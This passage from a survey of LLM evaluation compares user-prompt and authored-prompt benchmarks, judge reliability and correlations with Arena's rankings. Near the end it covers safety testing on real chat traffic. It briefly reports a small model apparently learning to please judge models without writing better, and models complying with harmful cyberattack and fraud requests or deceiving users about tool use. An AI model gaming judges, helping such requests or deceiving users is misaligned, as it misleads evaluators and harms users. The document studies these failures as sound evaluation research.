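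Filtering improved agreement with Arena's voters much more than it improved separability. The random WildChat prompts separated 34 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten models, but the published percentages imply that they ranked about nine of those 34 in the opposite order to the voters. The filtered prompts separated 39 pairs and reversed none.

This is surprising for the Arena samples, because Arena's own ranking comes from votes on unfiltered prompts. Voters and the judge model ranked the models differently on the same kind of prompt. One possible reason is that both responses to an easy prompt are usually correct, so the preference depends on style, and the judge model favors different styles than voters do. Li and colleagues didn't test this. If this explanation is right, filtering helps partly because it removes prompts on which the judge model's preferences match people's poorly.

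The choice of filtering model mattered little. Using Llama 3 70B instead of GPT-4 Turbo to score the prompts cost about $45, and the resulting benchmark had the same correlation with Arena, 96.4% on a set of ten models.

### Why easy and vague prompts make weak tests

A weak model and a strong one can both name the capital of Australia, so that question doesn't help show which is stronger. With a vague prompt such as "hi", there is no agreed standard for which greeting is better, so the verdict is close to random.

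Li and colleagues compared three pairs of models, such as Claude 3 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, on 50 prompts at each quality score. The stronger model's win rate tended to rise with the score. Users' votes showed the same pattern in the LMSYS-Chat-1M comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the effect is not only a result of using models as judges.

A small gap is also harder to detect. Suppose a stronger model wins 70% of the time on hard prompts and 50% on all others. With 500 hard prompts, the margin of error would be about 4 points, which leaves no doubt about which model is better. If only 18% of the 500 prompts are hard, as in the sample of Arena prompts, the expected win rate falls to 53.6%. With about the same margin of error, the two models could be equal. A developer would need more than 15,000 random prompts to be as certain as with 500 hard ones.

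### What the filters leave out

The seven qualities help explain why more than half of Arena-Hard is coding. A prompt can lack only one of them and still qualify, and a request for a birthday poem or for advice about a friend will usually lack at least technical accuracy and problem-solving. Li and colleagues show "Flirty Texting Strategies" as one of the low-scoring topics, and they acknowledge that the qualities may favour technical fields.

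The sampling makes the benchmark even less like everyday use. Each selected topic contributes two prompts, whether a hundred users or thousands asked about it. The benchmark also includes only English prompts and no follow-up questions.

WildBench is closer to its source because Lin and colleagues matched its mix of task categories to WildChat's and kept earlier turns of the conversations. But it also covers only English and leaves out the easiest requests, which are a large part of what people send to chatbots. A model that handles difficult programming tasks well could score highly on either benchmark even if it annoys users with long-winded answers to simple questions.

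### The choice of judge model

The choice of judge can affect the ranking as much as the filter does. Li and colleagues had four models each judge the same answers to the same Arena-Hard prompts, and also combined the verdicts of two of them.

| Judge | Spearman correlation with Arena | Separability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70.5% | 81.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 77.0% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.2% | 87.4% |
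| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro together | 96.5% | 89.5% |

Only the labels changed here. Carefully filtered prompts judged by Llama 3 70B did about as well as random Arena prompts judged by GPT-4 Turbo. A model that gives good answers isn't necessarily a good judge. Claude 3 Opus was among the highest-ranked models on Arena at the time, but its verdicts matched the voters' ranking far less well than Gemini's did. The best-known figure for Arena-Hard, a correlation of 98.6%, applies only when style control is used on both the votes and the judge's verdicts.

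Language models used as judges tend to favour related models. GPT-4 Turbo ranked five GPT models 0.6 places higher on average than Arena's voters did, and four Claude models one place lower. Adding Gemini's verdicts slightly overcorrected this bias, leaving the GPT models 0.4 places lower than the voters had ranked them and the Claude models half a place higher.

Lin and colleagues found no such dependence in WildBench. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large gave very similar results as judges, and they recommended using just one. WildBench's checklists may explain the difference, since they give every judge the same criteria for each task. But Lin and colleagues report no numbers for this test, so it is weaker evidence than the figures for Arena-Hard.

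More recent judges seem to differ less from one another. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) compared judges on random English prompts from Arena battles between 20 frequently tested models. With seven current models as judges, the Spearman correlations with the voters' ranking ran from 0.67 to 0.78. The confidence intervals were too wide (e.g. 0.47 to 0.92 for the judge with the highest correlation) to show which judge is better. Lushtaku and colleagues attribute the low correlations to the similar strength of the 20 models. The random prompts may be another reason, given what Li and colleagues found.

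The judges agreed with individual votes only slightly more than chance would predict, scoring between 0.11 and 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But when the researchers relabelled 200 prompts themselves, the researchers scored only 0.2. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in people's preferences. A judge can still produce a reasonable ranking because many of these differences cancel out over thousands of comparisons.

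A judge model can also give different verdicts on the same answers. Yorke repeatedly ran GPT-4.1 as judge on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard's current version, using the same answers from two models and setting randomness to zero. The overall score moved by about one point between runs, but the result (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Between the first two runs, verdicts moved towards one model on 56 prompts and towards the other on 49, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

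Changing the judge or its instructions had larger effects on single verdicts:

| Change | Prompts with a different outcome | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|
| None (repeat run) | 21.2% | about 1 point |
| Instructions that put accuracy first | 26.9% | −0.5 points |
| Verdict without reasoning, and shorter instructions | 41.6% | −4.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 38.3% | +0.2 points |
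| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 35.0% | −4.0 points |

Yorke chose two models with nearly equal scores, which makes close calls common. Fewer verdicts would probably change if one model were strong and the other weak. But some changes were serious. On one programming task, GPT-4.1 judged a program that failed all three examples in the prompt decisively better than one that passed them, then reversed its choice in a later run.

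A one-point error may not matter to a developer who wants to know which of two models is better overall. It can matter on a crowded leaderboard, where three identical runs ranked the same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. The changing verdicts are a bigger problem for anyone who uses them as preference labels to train a reward model, because each label then counts individually.

### The choice of baseline

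Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 baseline models on the current version of Arena-Hard. They found that the baseline matters about as much as the judge, and that the best and worst models make poor baselines. If the baseline beats nearly every model on nearly every prompt, the results are almost all losses and reveal little about which losing model is better. A very weak baseline causes the same problem with wins. Lin and colleagues had also found the highest correlation with Arena when they used Claude 3 Haiku, the middle of their three baselines.

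Even with a good baseline, 500 or 750 prompts are too few for some purposes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that benchmarks of the usual size can't reliably distinguish models of similar quality.

### Arena-Hard 2.0 and current use

LMArena released version 2.0 of Arena-Hard in spring 2025. It has 750 prompts, with 500 in a "hard" set and 250 requests for creative writing. Yorke counted 253 coding and 247 mathematics prompts in the hard set. The benchmark now includes creative writing, which the seven qualities tended to exclude, but many other everyday requests are still missing.

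The baseline is o3-mini for the hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. The official leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5 as judge and applies style control, while the software's default judge is GPT-4.1. The dataset was last updated on 1 May 2025, according to its listing, LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto*.

Version 2.0 is much harder for small models than the old version. Lushtaku and colleagues tested Olmo 3 7B on both with the same judge, and its win rate fell from 51% to 13%. Three other small models, which had scored 20%, 13% and 7% on the old version, all scored 1% or 2% on the new one, so version 2.0 hardly separates them. Both the prompts and the baseline had changed, so it is unclear from this test which caused the drop.

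*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports that OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 86.8% on the hard prompts and 92.4% on creative writing. Models have improved a great deal since. If Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right about baselines, o3-mini is now too weak a baseline to show clearly which of the best models is ahead.

Developers still use version 2.0 of Arena-Hard in 2026, but often with settings other than the official ones, so scores on the same prompts can be based on quite different labels. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) and *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) both use GPT-4.1 as judge and leave out style control to make their scores comparable with those published by other developers, though not with those on the official leaderboard. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) grades responses from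 1 to 10 for creativity, relevance and language instead of comparing them with a baseline.

Researchers also use the benchmark to evaluate training methods, and one result suggests that models can learn to score well with its judge without writing better. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the verdicts of a judge model scored 90.8% on creative writing. Only o3 scored higher, and GPT-4.1 reached 78.6%. So small a model is unlikely to write better than almost all the leading models of 2025. It more probably learned what judge models reward, but only human readers could determine which explanation is right.

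m-Arena-Hard is a multilingual version of Arena-Hard, with prompts machine-translated into 23 languages. Users wrote the original prompts but not the translations, which may differ from what speakers of those languages ask. The original judge for m-Arena-Hard was GPT-4o, which OpenAI is retiring, and once it is gone nobody can repeat the original test exactly. Partly for this reason, Lushtaku and colleagues built software that runs Arena-Hard, m-Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench with any judge, including models that researchers can download and keep. It also records the settings of each run.

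WildBench has changed less. Lin and colleagues planned regular updates and released one version in March 2024 and a second in May 2024. As of March 2026, their collection still listed a working leaderboard for the second version and no third version. The first version's leaderboard, AI2's *WildBench-V1-legacy*, shows an error message.

The later leaderboard also ranks models by a new metric, WB-Elo. *WB-Elo Computation* explains that each model starts with its Arena rating, or 1,000 if it has none, and that WildBench results then adjust this value. Any close match between WB-Elo and Arena's ranking is therefore partly due to the starting values.

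Researchers can still reuse old results from both benchmarks, because a database from Stanford University's AIMS Lab holds scores for individual prompts. Its *arena hard* entry covers 72 models on the original 500 prompts, with models from 2024 at the top. Its entry for WildBench, the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, covers 71 models and lists WildBench as not yet saturated, meaning that the best models still have room to improve.

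## Whether models rank differently on user prompts and authored prompts

The clearest way to test whether the source of prompts affects a ranking is to give the same models both kinds of prompt and have the same judges compare the responses. Few studies have done this. Most compare whole benchmarks, which also differ in their judges, baselines and scoring, or measure how closely each benchmark's ranking matches Arena's.

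### Early comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, on prompts from OpenAI's customers. The customers had typed these prompts into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. The paper compared InstructGPT with two other versions of GPT-3, one trained on FLAN and one on T0. These are large collections of public datasets for tasks such as classification and question answering, with written instructions for each task. On prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, paid labelers preferred InstructGPT's response to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. This was probably partly because classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while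 open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

On customers' prompts, labelers preferred the finished InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some public tests. These were two tests of reading comprehension, one of choosing plausible endings for short texts and one of translating French into English. Mixing ordinary training text into the RLHF stage greatly reduced these losses.

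However, the scoring method changed along with the prompts. People chose between responses to the customers' prompts, while the public tests scored answers automatically. The customers' prompts also suited InstructGPT, because people had typed them into earlier versions of it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with GPT-3 on prompts that customers had sent to ordinary GPT-3 models, and the results hardly changed.

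A year later, *Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) compared two models using the same raters and changed only the prompts. One model, Koala, was a Berkeley chatbot trained partly on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. The other, Stanford's Alpaca, was trained on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. About 100 MTurk workers compared the two chatbots' responses, without knowing which was which, on 180 authored prompts from the Self-Instruct dataset and 180 queries that users had posted online.

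Koala and Alpaca did about equally well on the authored prompts. On the user prompts, raters preferred Koala nearly half the time and Alpaca about 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. If each prompt counts once, Koala won roughly 86 to 54, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

Geng and colleagues point out that the Self-Instruct prompts resembled Alpaca's training data and the user queries resembled Koala's, so each chatbot had an advantage on one set. The experiment therefore shows that a model does better on the kind of prompt it was trained on. A third model trained on neither kind might have done equally well on both. A second version of Koala, trained only on ChatGPT conversations and answers, did slightly better than the main version on both sets, so their ranking didn't depend on the prompts.

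Dubois and colleagues used more models to check how well AlpacaEval's 805 prompts stand in for the messages from Alpaca's public demonstration. They hand-picked 200 of these messages, excluding any that contained personal information, were toxic or asked the chatbot about itself. Eleven models answered both sets, and the same simulated judges, a group of language models with varied instructions, compared each answer with that of an older OpenAI model. The win rates on the two sets agreed closely, with a squared correlation of 0.97.

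This is the cleanest of the early experiments, but the test was easy to pass. The models ranged from the base version of LLaMA 7B, which had no training in following instructions and won 11% of its comparisons, to GPT-4, which won 79%. Almost any sensible set of prompts would put those two in the right order. The 805 prompts also include many of Koala's user queries, so the test didn't compare user prompts with purely authored ones. The result is still compatible with Koala's, because a correlation over 11 very different models can be close to perfect even if two similar models change places.

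### WildBench's correlation with Arena

Later benchmarks relied on Arena for evidence. WildBench's best-known result is a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with Arena scores, compared with 0.91 for Arena-Hard and 0.87 to 0.89 for AlpacaEval. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

Fourteen models had scores on all three benchmarks, but Lin and colleagues' headline figures cover only the six with the highest Arena scores. They prioritized the top models because new models will have to compete with those. The Arena scores come from votes on hard English prompts in May 2024.

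| Benchmark | Pearson, top 6 models | Pearson, all 14 | Spearman, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench, WB-Reward | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| WildBench, WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.965 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.892 | 0.951 | 0.924 |
| AlpacaEval, uncorrected | 0.865 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| Average length of responses | 0.472 | 0.554 | 0.376 |

Over all 14 models, Arena's scores correlate more closely with AlpacaEval's (0.95) than with Arena-Hard's (0.925), although Arena-Hard is slightly ahead by Spearman correlation. If user prompts were the decisive factor, Arena-Hard and WildBench should both be ahead of AlpacaEval. A moderate correlation means little, since response length alone gives 0.55 (last row).

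Six models are too few to show whether WildBench or Arena-Hard follows Arena's order better, though both probably do follow it among strong models. A rough 95% interval for WildBench's correlation of 0.984 runs from 0.86 to 0.998, and one for Arena-Hard's 0.909 runs from 0.37 to 0.99. Because both correlations use the same six Arena scores, comparing them requires a test that allows for this, not just a check of whether the intervals overlap. Williams's test does so and gives a p-value of about 0.18, so a gap this large would not be unusual if the two benchmarks followed Arena's order equally well.

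Replacing a single model can also change the correlations substantially. The sixth model was Llama 3 8B, with an Arena score of 1,144, and the seventh was Qwen1.5 72B, with 1,143. Replacing Llama with Qwen lowers WildBench's correlation from 0.98 to 0.90, Arena-Hard's from 0.91 to 0.86 and length-controlled AlpacaEval's from 0.89 to 0.72. WildBench still has the highest correlation, which is some evidence in its favour, but the two calculations share five of their six models.

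Even a reliable lead wouldn't show that WildBench's prompts caused it, because WildBench also gives its judge a checklist for every task, and WB-Reward uses three baselines while the other two benchmarks use one each.

### Separability and confidence agreement

Correlations don't account for how certain each score is, so Li and colleagues introduced separability and confidence agreement when they tested Arena-Hard. An invented example with four models shows how these measures differ from a Spearman correlation. Each cell gives a 95% confidence interval.

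| Model | Arena score | Benchmark X, grade out of 10 | Benchmark Y, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,245–1,255 | 8.8–9.4 | 60–64% |
| B | 1,225–1,235 | 8.6–9.2 | 66–70% |
| C | 1,205–1,215 | 8.5–9.1 | 50–54% |
| D | 1,145–1,155 | 7.6–8.2 | 20–24% |

Four models, A, B, C and D, form six pairs, and Arena separates all six. Benchmark X ranks the models in the same order, so its Spearman correlation with Arena is 100%. But on X the confidence intervals of A, B and C overlap, so X separates only the three pairs that include D, and its separability is 3/6, or 50%. Those three pairs each score +1 for confidence agreement and the other three score 0, so the average is 0.5.

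Benchmark Y separates all six pairs but puts B above A, so its Spearman correlation is only 80%. Five pairs score +1 and one scores −1, which gives a confidence agreement of 4/6, or 0.67, higher than X's. Confidence agreement rewards narrow intervals enough to make up for an occasional confident mistake. However, a developer choosing between A and B couldn't tell from X which is better, and would pick the wrong one based on Y.

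Li and colleagues applied these measures to 20 models from Arena's ranking of April 2024:

| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 from users | 805 from earlier test sets | 80 from researchers, each with a follow-up |
| Spearman correlation | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Confidence agreement | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |

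Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench have similar Spearman correlations with the Arena ranking. In a ranking of 20 models, each correlation means that a model is typically two or three places from its Arena position. The benchmarks differ much more in separability. Arena-Hard separates 166 of the 190 model pairs, AlpacaEval 158 and MT-Bench only 43.

MT-Bench's low figure is due more to its small number of prompts than to who wrote them. Confidence intervals narrow with the square root of the number of prompts, so ten times as many prompts would make MT-Bench's intervals about a third as wide. AlpacaEval has that many prompts, most of them authored, and it separates nearly as many pairs of models as Arena-Hard. MT-Bench's ranking is roughly right overall, but a developer can't use it to tell which of two similar models is better.

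The confidence agreement figures don't quite fit their definition. Arena separated only 85.8% of the pairs, so an average over all pairs couldn't exceed 85.8%. Arena-Hard's 90.9% is possible only if the average leaves out pairs that Arena couldn't separate. This affects all three benchmarks alike and doesn't change their order.

### What the 98.6% figure compares

Arena-Hard's best-known correlation, 98.6%, is higher than the 93.2% in the table, although both figures use the same prompts and responses. The difference comes from the ranking used for comparison and from style control.

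The 93.2% correlation uses all English votes on Arena. When Li and colleagues used only the votes on hard English prompts, it rose to 96.7%. Arena-Hard was the same, but the votes now came from prompts more like its own, and people ranked the models slightly differently on those prompts. The correlation reached 98.6% when Li and colleagues also applied style control, which corrects for length and formatting, to the votes and the judge's verdicts. The 98.6% therefore measures how well the benchmark predicts votes on hard prompts after that correction, not how well it predicts what people choose when they use a chatbot for everything.

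AlpacaEval's correlation was 91.9% with all English votes but 88.1% with the style-controlled votes on hard prompts. Arena-Hard had a 94.9% correlation with the same style-controlled votes, without correcting its own verdicts for style. Its lead over AlpacaEval therefore grew from about 1 point to 7 when the reference became more like Arena-Hard.

Arena-Hard has a further advantage over AlpacaEval and WildBench, because its prompts come from the platform whose ranking it is meant to predict. But using Arena prompts isn't enough to predict that ranking well. On the same 20 models, the better of two random samples of Arena prompts reached only 72.5%, compared with 89.9% for MT-Bench. The judging procedures differed, and the judge saw the answers to each random prompt in only one order, but a gap this large makes it hard to argue that user prompts are better simply because users wrote them.

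### Changing only the prompts

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval give their judges different instructions and verdict scales, so their correlations with Arena can't show how much the prompts contribute. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 18 models answer the prompts of both benchmarks, then used the same judge and scoring method for both. In the simplest version, the judge picked the better of two models' responses, then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. The Bradley-Terry formula turned the results into a ranking. The table gives each ranking's Spearman correlation with Arena for some of the judges.

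| Judge | AlpacaEval prompts | Arena-Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.944 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.911 | 0.938 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.901 | 0.934 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.682 | 0.810 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.486 | 0.841 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.525 | 0.744 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.635 | 0.666 |

Arena-Hard's prompts gave the higher correlation whichever of the 12 judges was used. The gain was between 0.03 and 0.06 with the three best judges and much larger with several weaker ones. The judges all assessed the same 18 models, so these results aren't 12 independent confirmations.

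Gao and colleagues also tried other scoring methods, and AlpacaEval's prompts did better than Arena-Hard's in 5 of the 48 combinations in their main comparison. Their statement that Arena-Hard's prompts always do better is therefore not quite true. When Llama 3.1 70B graded each response separately and the researchers turned its grades into pairwise wins, the correlation was 0.884 on AlpacaEval's prompts and 0.721 on Arena-Hard's.

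The scoring method can matter more than the prompts. On AlpacaEval's prompts, GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.884 to 0.662 when it had to choose among five verdicts, as Arena-Hard's judge does, instead of just naming a winner. On Arena-Hard's prompts, the same change lowered the correlation by only 0.02.

The experiment shows that Arena-Hard's prompts usually predict Arena's ranking better. This could be because they come from users or because a filter selected them for difficulty. The filter probably accounts for most of the gain, since random Arena prompts did poorly in the tests by Li and colleagues. Testing authored prompts that had gone through the same filter would settle the question.

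Difficult prompts may help partly by producing clearer verdicts. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, had GPT-4o compare 15 models' responses with a baseline's and discarded every case where swapping the order of the responses changed its choice. This removed 58% of the cases on AlpacaEval and 51% on Arena-Hard. The two benchmarks used different baselines, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

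### Models of similar strength

A high correlation over a wide range of models is only weak evidence that a benchmark ranks similar models well. Gao and colleagues measured how well benchmarks do this with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They calculated it first for all pairs and then only for pairs with close Arena scores. They left out pairs whose Arena intervals overlapped, so uncertainty about the voters' ranking can't explain the results.

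Agreement fell sharply for almost every combination of prompts and judge. With AlpacaEval's prompts and GPT-4o as judge, tau was about 25 points lower for models around 40 Arena points apart, which means roughly 12 more pairs in every hundred were in the wrong order. By Arena's formula, a model with a 40-point lead wins 56% of the time, which is a realistic difference between two versions of a model that a developer might want to compare. Agreement also fell with Arena-Hard's prompts.

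### Models that change places

The best-known reversal involves a version of Llama 3 8B that researchers had trained with SimPO, a method that, like DPO, learns directly from preference pairs. Lin and colleagues compared its results with those of the original model and of Llama 3 70B:

| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | WB-Reward | WB-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22.9 | 20.6 | −14.6 | 45.7 |
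| Llama 3 8B with SimPO | 44.7 | 33.8 | 14.0 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4 | 41.1 | 21.0 | 60.4 |

SimPO improved the small model considerably on all three benchmarks. The small model moved 10 points ahead of a model almost nine times its size on AlpacaEval, but stayed about 7 points behind it on the two benchmarks made from user prompts.

Lin and colleagues blame AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and its instructions to the judge for the reversal. WildBench provides some evidence for the first explanation, because its judge and instructions stay the same across tasks. On its information-seeking and creative tasks, the SimPO model did about as well as Llama 3 70B. More than half of AlpacaEval's prompts ask for information, so a model that is strong on those prompts will do well on it even if it is weaker elsewhere. If this explanation is right, the reversal depends on what the prompts ask for,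 and an authored set with more coding and mathematics might not have produced it. The comparison includes no Arena score for the SimPO model, so it can't show which order voters would have chosen.

In the data from Liu and colleagues, length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena's voters put two models in opposite order. Gemma 2 9B scored 44.9% on AlpacaEval and Llama 3.1 405B scored 39.2%, but the voters ranked the Llama model 22nd and the much smaller Gemma model 74th. The Llama model also scored well above the Gemma model on Arena-Hard, at 65.7% against 40.5%.

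The reversal comes from AlpacaEval's length correction rather than its prompts. The uncorrected win rates, 33.6% for Llama and 29.1% for Gemma, put the two models in the same order as Arena, and both versions of the score use the same prompts, responses and verdicts.

### Whether the correlations hold for newer models

Length control raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, according to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Liu and colleagues later repeated the comparison with 23 models and Arena's style-controlled ranking of April 2025, and found a correlation of 0.75.

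Liu and colleagues also included two benchmarks that don't rely on a judge's preferences, IFEval and the hard subset of MixEval. IFEval consists of 541 authored prompts with precise instructions, for example about format, and a program checks whether the response follows them. MixEval matches real user queries with similar questions from existing tests, so its questions and answers are authored but its mix of subjects comes from users. Most of the answers are multiple-choice or only a few words long. A model is needed only to compare short answers with the correct ones, and testing a model on MixEval costs about 10 cents.

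| Benchmark | Prompts | Labels | Spearman correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Authored | Program | 0.919 |
| Arena-Hard | Users' | Judge model | 0.905 |
| MixEval, hard subset | Authored, matched to users' queries | Known answers | 0.816 |
| AlpacaEval, uncorrected | Mostly authored | Judge model | 0.761 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Mostly authored | Judge model | 0.746 |

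IFEval followed the voters' ranking most closely, though it has only authored prompts and no judge of quality. With 23 models, rough 95% intervals run from 0.82 to 0.97 for IFEval and from 0.79 to 0.96 for Arena-Hard, which is too close to tell which is better. But IFEval's result does show that a benchmark can predict users' votes without user prompts. MixEval's result also supports this, since it matches the subjects of users' queries but followed the ranking less closely than IFEval, which doesn't try to match them.

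Other benchmarks are still useful alongside IFEval. When Liu and colleagues averaged each model's ranks on IFEval and Arena-Hard, the correlation rose to 0.946, higher than for either benchmark alone. Averaging with IFEval also raised the correlation for length-controlled AlpacaEval from 0.746 to 0.925. IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions exactly, and a judge model may miss small failures to do so when it compares two long responses.

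All the benchmarks correlated less well with Arena than their makers had reported, and the correlations for AlpacaEval and MixEval fell the most. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is because the stronger models in their test are harder to rank. The reference ranking had also changed, since the older figures for AlpacaEval used votes without style control. The results don't cover the best models of the time, because the strongest of the 23 models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was tenth on Arena.

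Tests that hardly resemble a conversation can also correlate highly with Arena. In AlignEval, built by Liu and colleagues, the tested models pick the better of two existing responses to an Arena-Hard prompt instead of writing their own. Their score measures how often they agree with a strong judge model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, the correlation with Arena was 0.885, almost as high as Arena-Hard's. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a test made from recent scientific papers, with tasks such as putting passages in the right order and predicting what comes next. The test reached a correlation of up to 0.70. Better models tend to be better at most things, so a benchmark can follow Arena's ranking fairly well without prompts like those of Arena's users.

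Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared judges' rankings of 22 models from 2025, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with human scores from September 2025. They found that middling models make the best baselines for every judge they tried on Arena-Hard, and found the same on AlpacaEval's prompts in a smaller test with 11 models. The correlation with Arena therefore depends partly on the baseline for both sources of prompts.

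*LivingArena* (2026), the newest comparison, ranked ten models with two tests that both use questions written by language models but differ in almost every other way. In its own test, models question one another and are ranked on whether their questions are valid and expose another model's weaknesses, and on how many answers are correct. In the other test, Auto-Arena, two models answer an examiner's question, criticise each other's answers and revise their own, and a committee of judge models assesses the whole debate.

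The LivingArena and Auto-Arena rankings had almost no correlation (−0.018). GPT-5.5 came first in LivingArena and fifth in Auto-Arena, while Claude Opus 4.7 came seventh in LivingArena and first in Auto-Arena. The correlation with LivingArena was 0.55 on the Auto-Arena questions for which the judges had written a reference answer, and −0.24 on the others. With only ten models, the true correlation between the full rankings could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. Still, the ranking of the leading models can evidently differ as much between two tests with authored prompts as it has between any user-prompt benchmark and an authored one, because winning a debate and giving a correct answer require different abilities.

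## Safety and honesty tests on real traffic and on authored prompts

A benchmark of general quality is useful if it ranks models correctly. Developers often need safety tests to also estimate how frequently a model will do something harmful or dishonest once people use it. That frequency depends on what people ask, so a test can rank two models correctly and still overstate both models' failure rates a hundredfold.

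### Harmful requests from chat logs

Toxicity detectors flag abusive or otherwise harmful text so that a chatbot's operator can block it. Researchers had mostly tested them on social media content. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark built from real user queries to an open-source chatbot. Detectors trained on existing toxicity datasets had clear shortcomings on these queries, likely because users can politely ask a chatbot for something harmful, without the hostile words that hostile posts usually contain.

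ToxicChat compared users' messages with social media posts rather than with authored prompts, and it tested detectors rather than chatbots. Newer tests give users' harmful requests to the models themselves. In December 2026 Arena published a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Arena searched 180,000 real conversations and picked out 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Each model received each request five times, with tools but no internet connection, and other models graded whether it had actually helped.

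The models complied in about 15% of runs on average. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, and 44.2% for M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax. M3.1 Flash complied with 68.3% of the requests at least once in five runs. If every request had had the same 44.2% chance in each run, it would have complied at least once with about 95% of them. The model must therefore have complied repeatedly with some requests and consistently refused others, so its score depends heavily on which requests Arena picked. The mix of subjects also matters, because the models complied with 18.9% of requests about fraud and 11.6% of those about cyberattacks.

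None of these percentages describes ordinary use, because the 735 requests make up only 0.4% of the conversations that Arena searched. If no other conversation contained a dangerous request, a model that complied with 15% of the 735 would do so in about 0.06% of all the conversations. Users wrote the prompts in both calculations, so the difference between the two rates comes only from how the prompts were selected.

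The test also found failures that a chat-only test would miss. In 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before refusing. Models complied in 26.9% of the runs they began with a tool call and 2.1% of those they began with text. This doesn't prove that starting with text makes a model safer, since a model that is about to refuse is unlikely to call a tool first.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from earlier conversations

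A developer with its own chat logs can estimate how often a new model will misbehave before releasing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. They draw a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The unreleased model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
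4. A judge model checks every response for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same judge checks real conversations with the new model, which shows how accurate the forecast was.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying details and included only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's own staff, so the results don't cover everything people do with ChatGPT. The judge looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some were forbidden content, such as sexual material, and others were dishonest or unwanted actions, such as deceiving the user about tool use.

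They compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of tests that OpenAI reports in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. These prompts also come from users, but OpenAI chose them because earlier models had misbehaved on them. This therefore compares random with selected user prompts, much as Li and colleagues did for Arena-Hard. Here the random prompts did better.

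In 13 cases, the real rate of some type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7, which is about chance. Thirteen cases are few, but the result is plausible because prompts on which an old model failed can show whether the new one has fixed those failures, not whether it fails more often elsewhere. Arena-Hard's filter, by contrast, helps to rank models but doesn't estimate how often anything happens.

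The forecasts of actual rates were useful but rough. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, which a developer would already know from the previous model. Williams and colleagues therefore also tested the simplest forecast, that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average. In the 11 categories a developer most needs to know about, where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation did better in 8.

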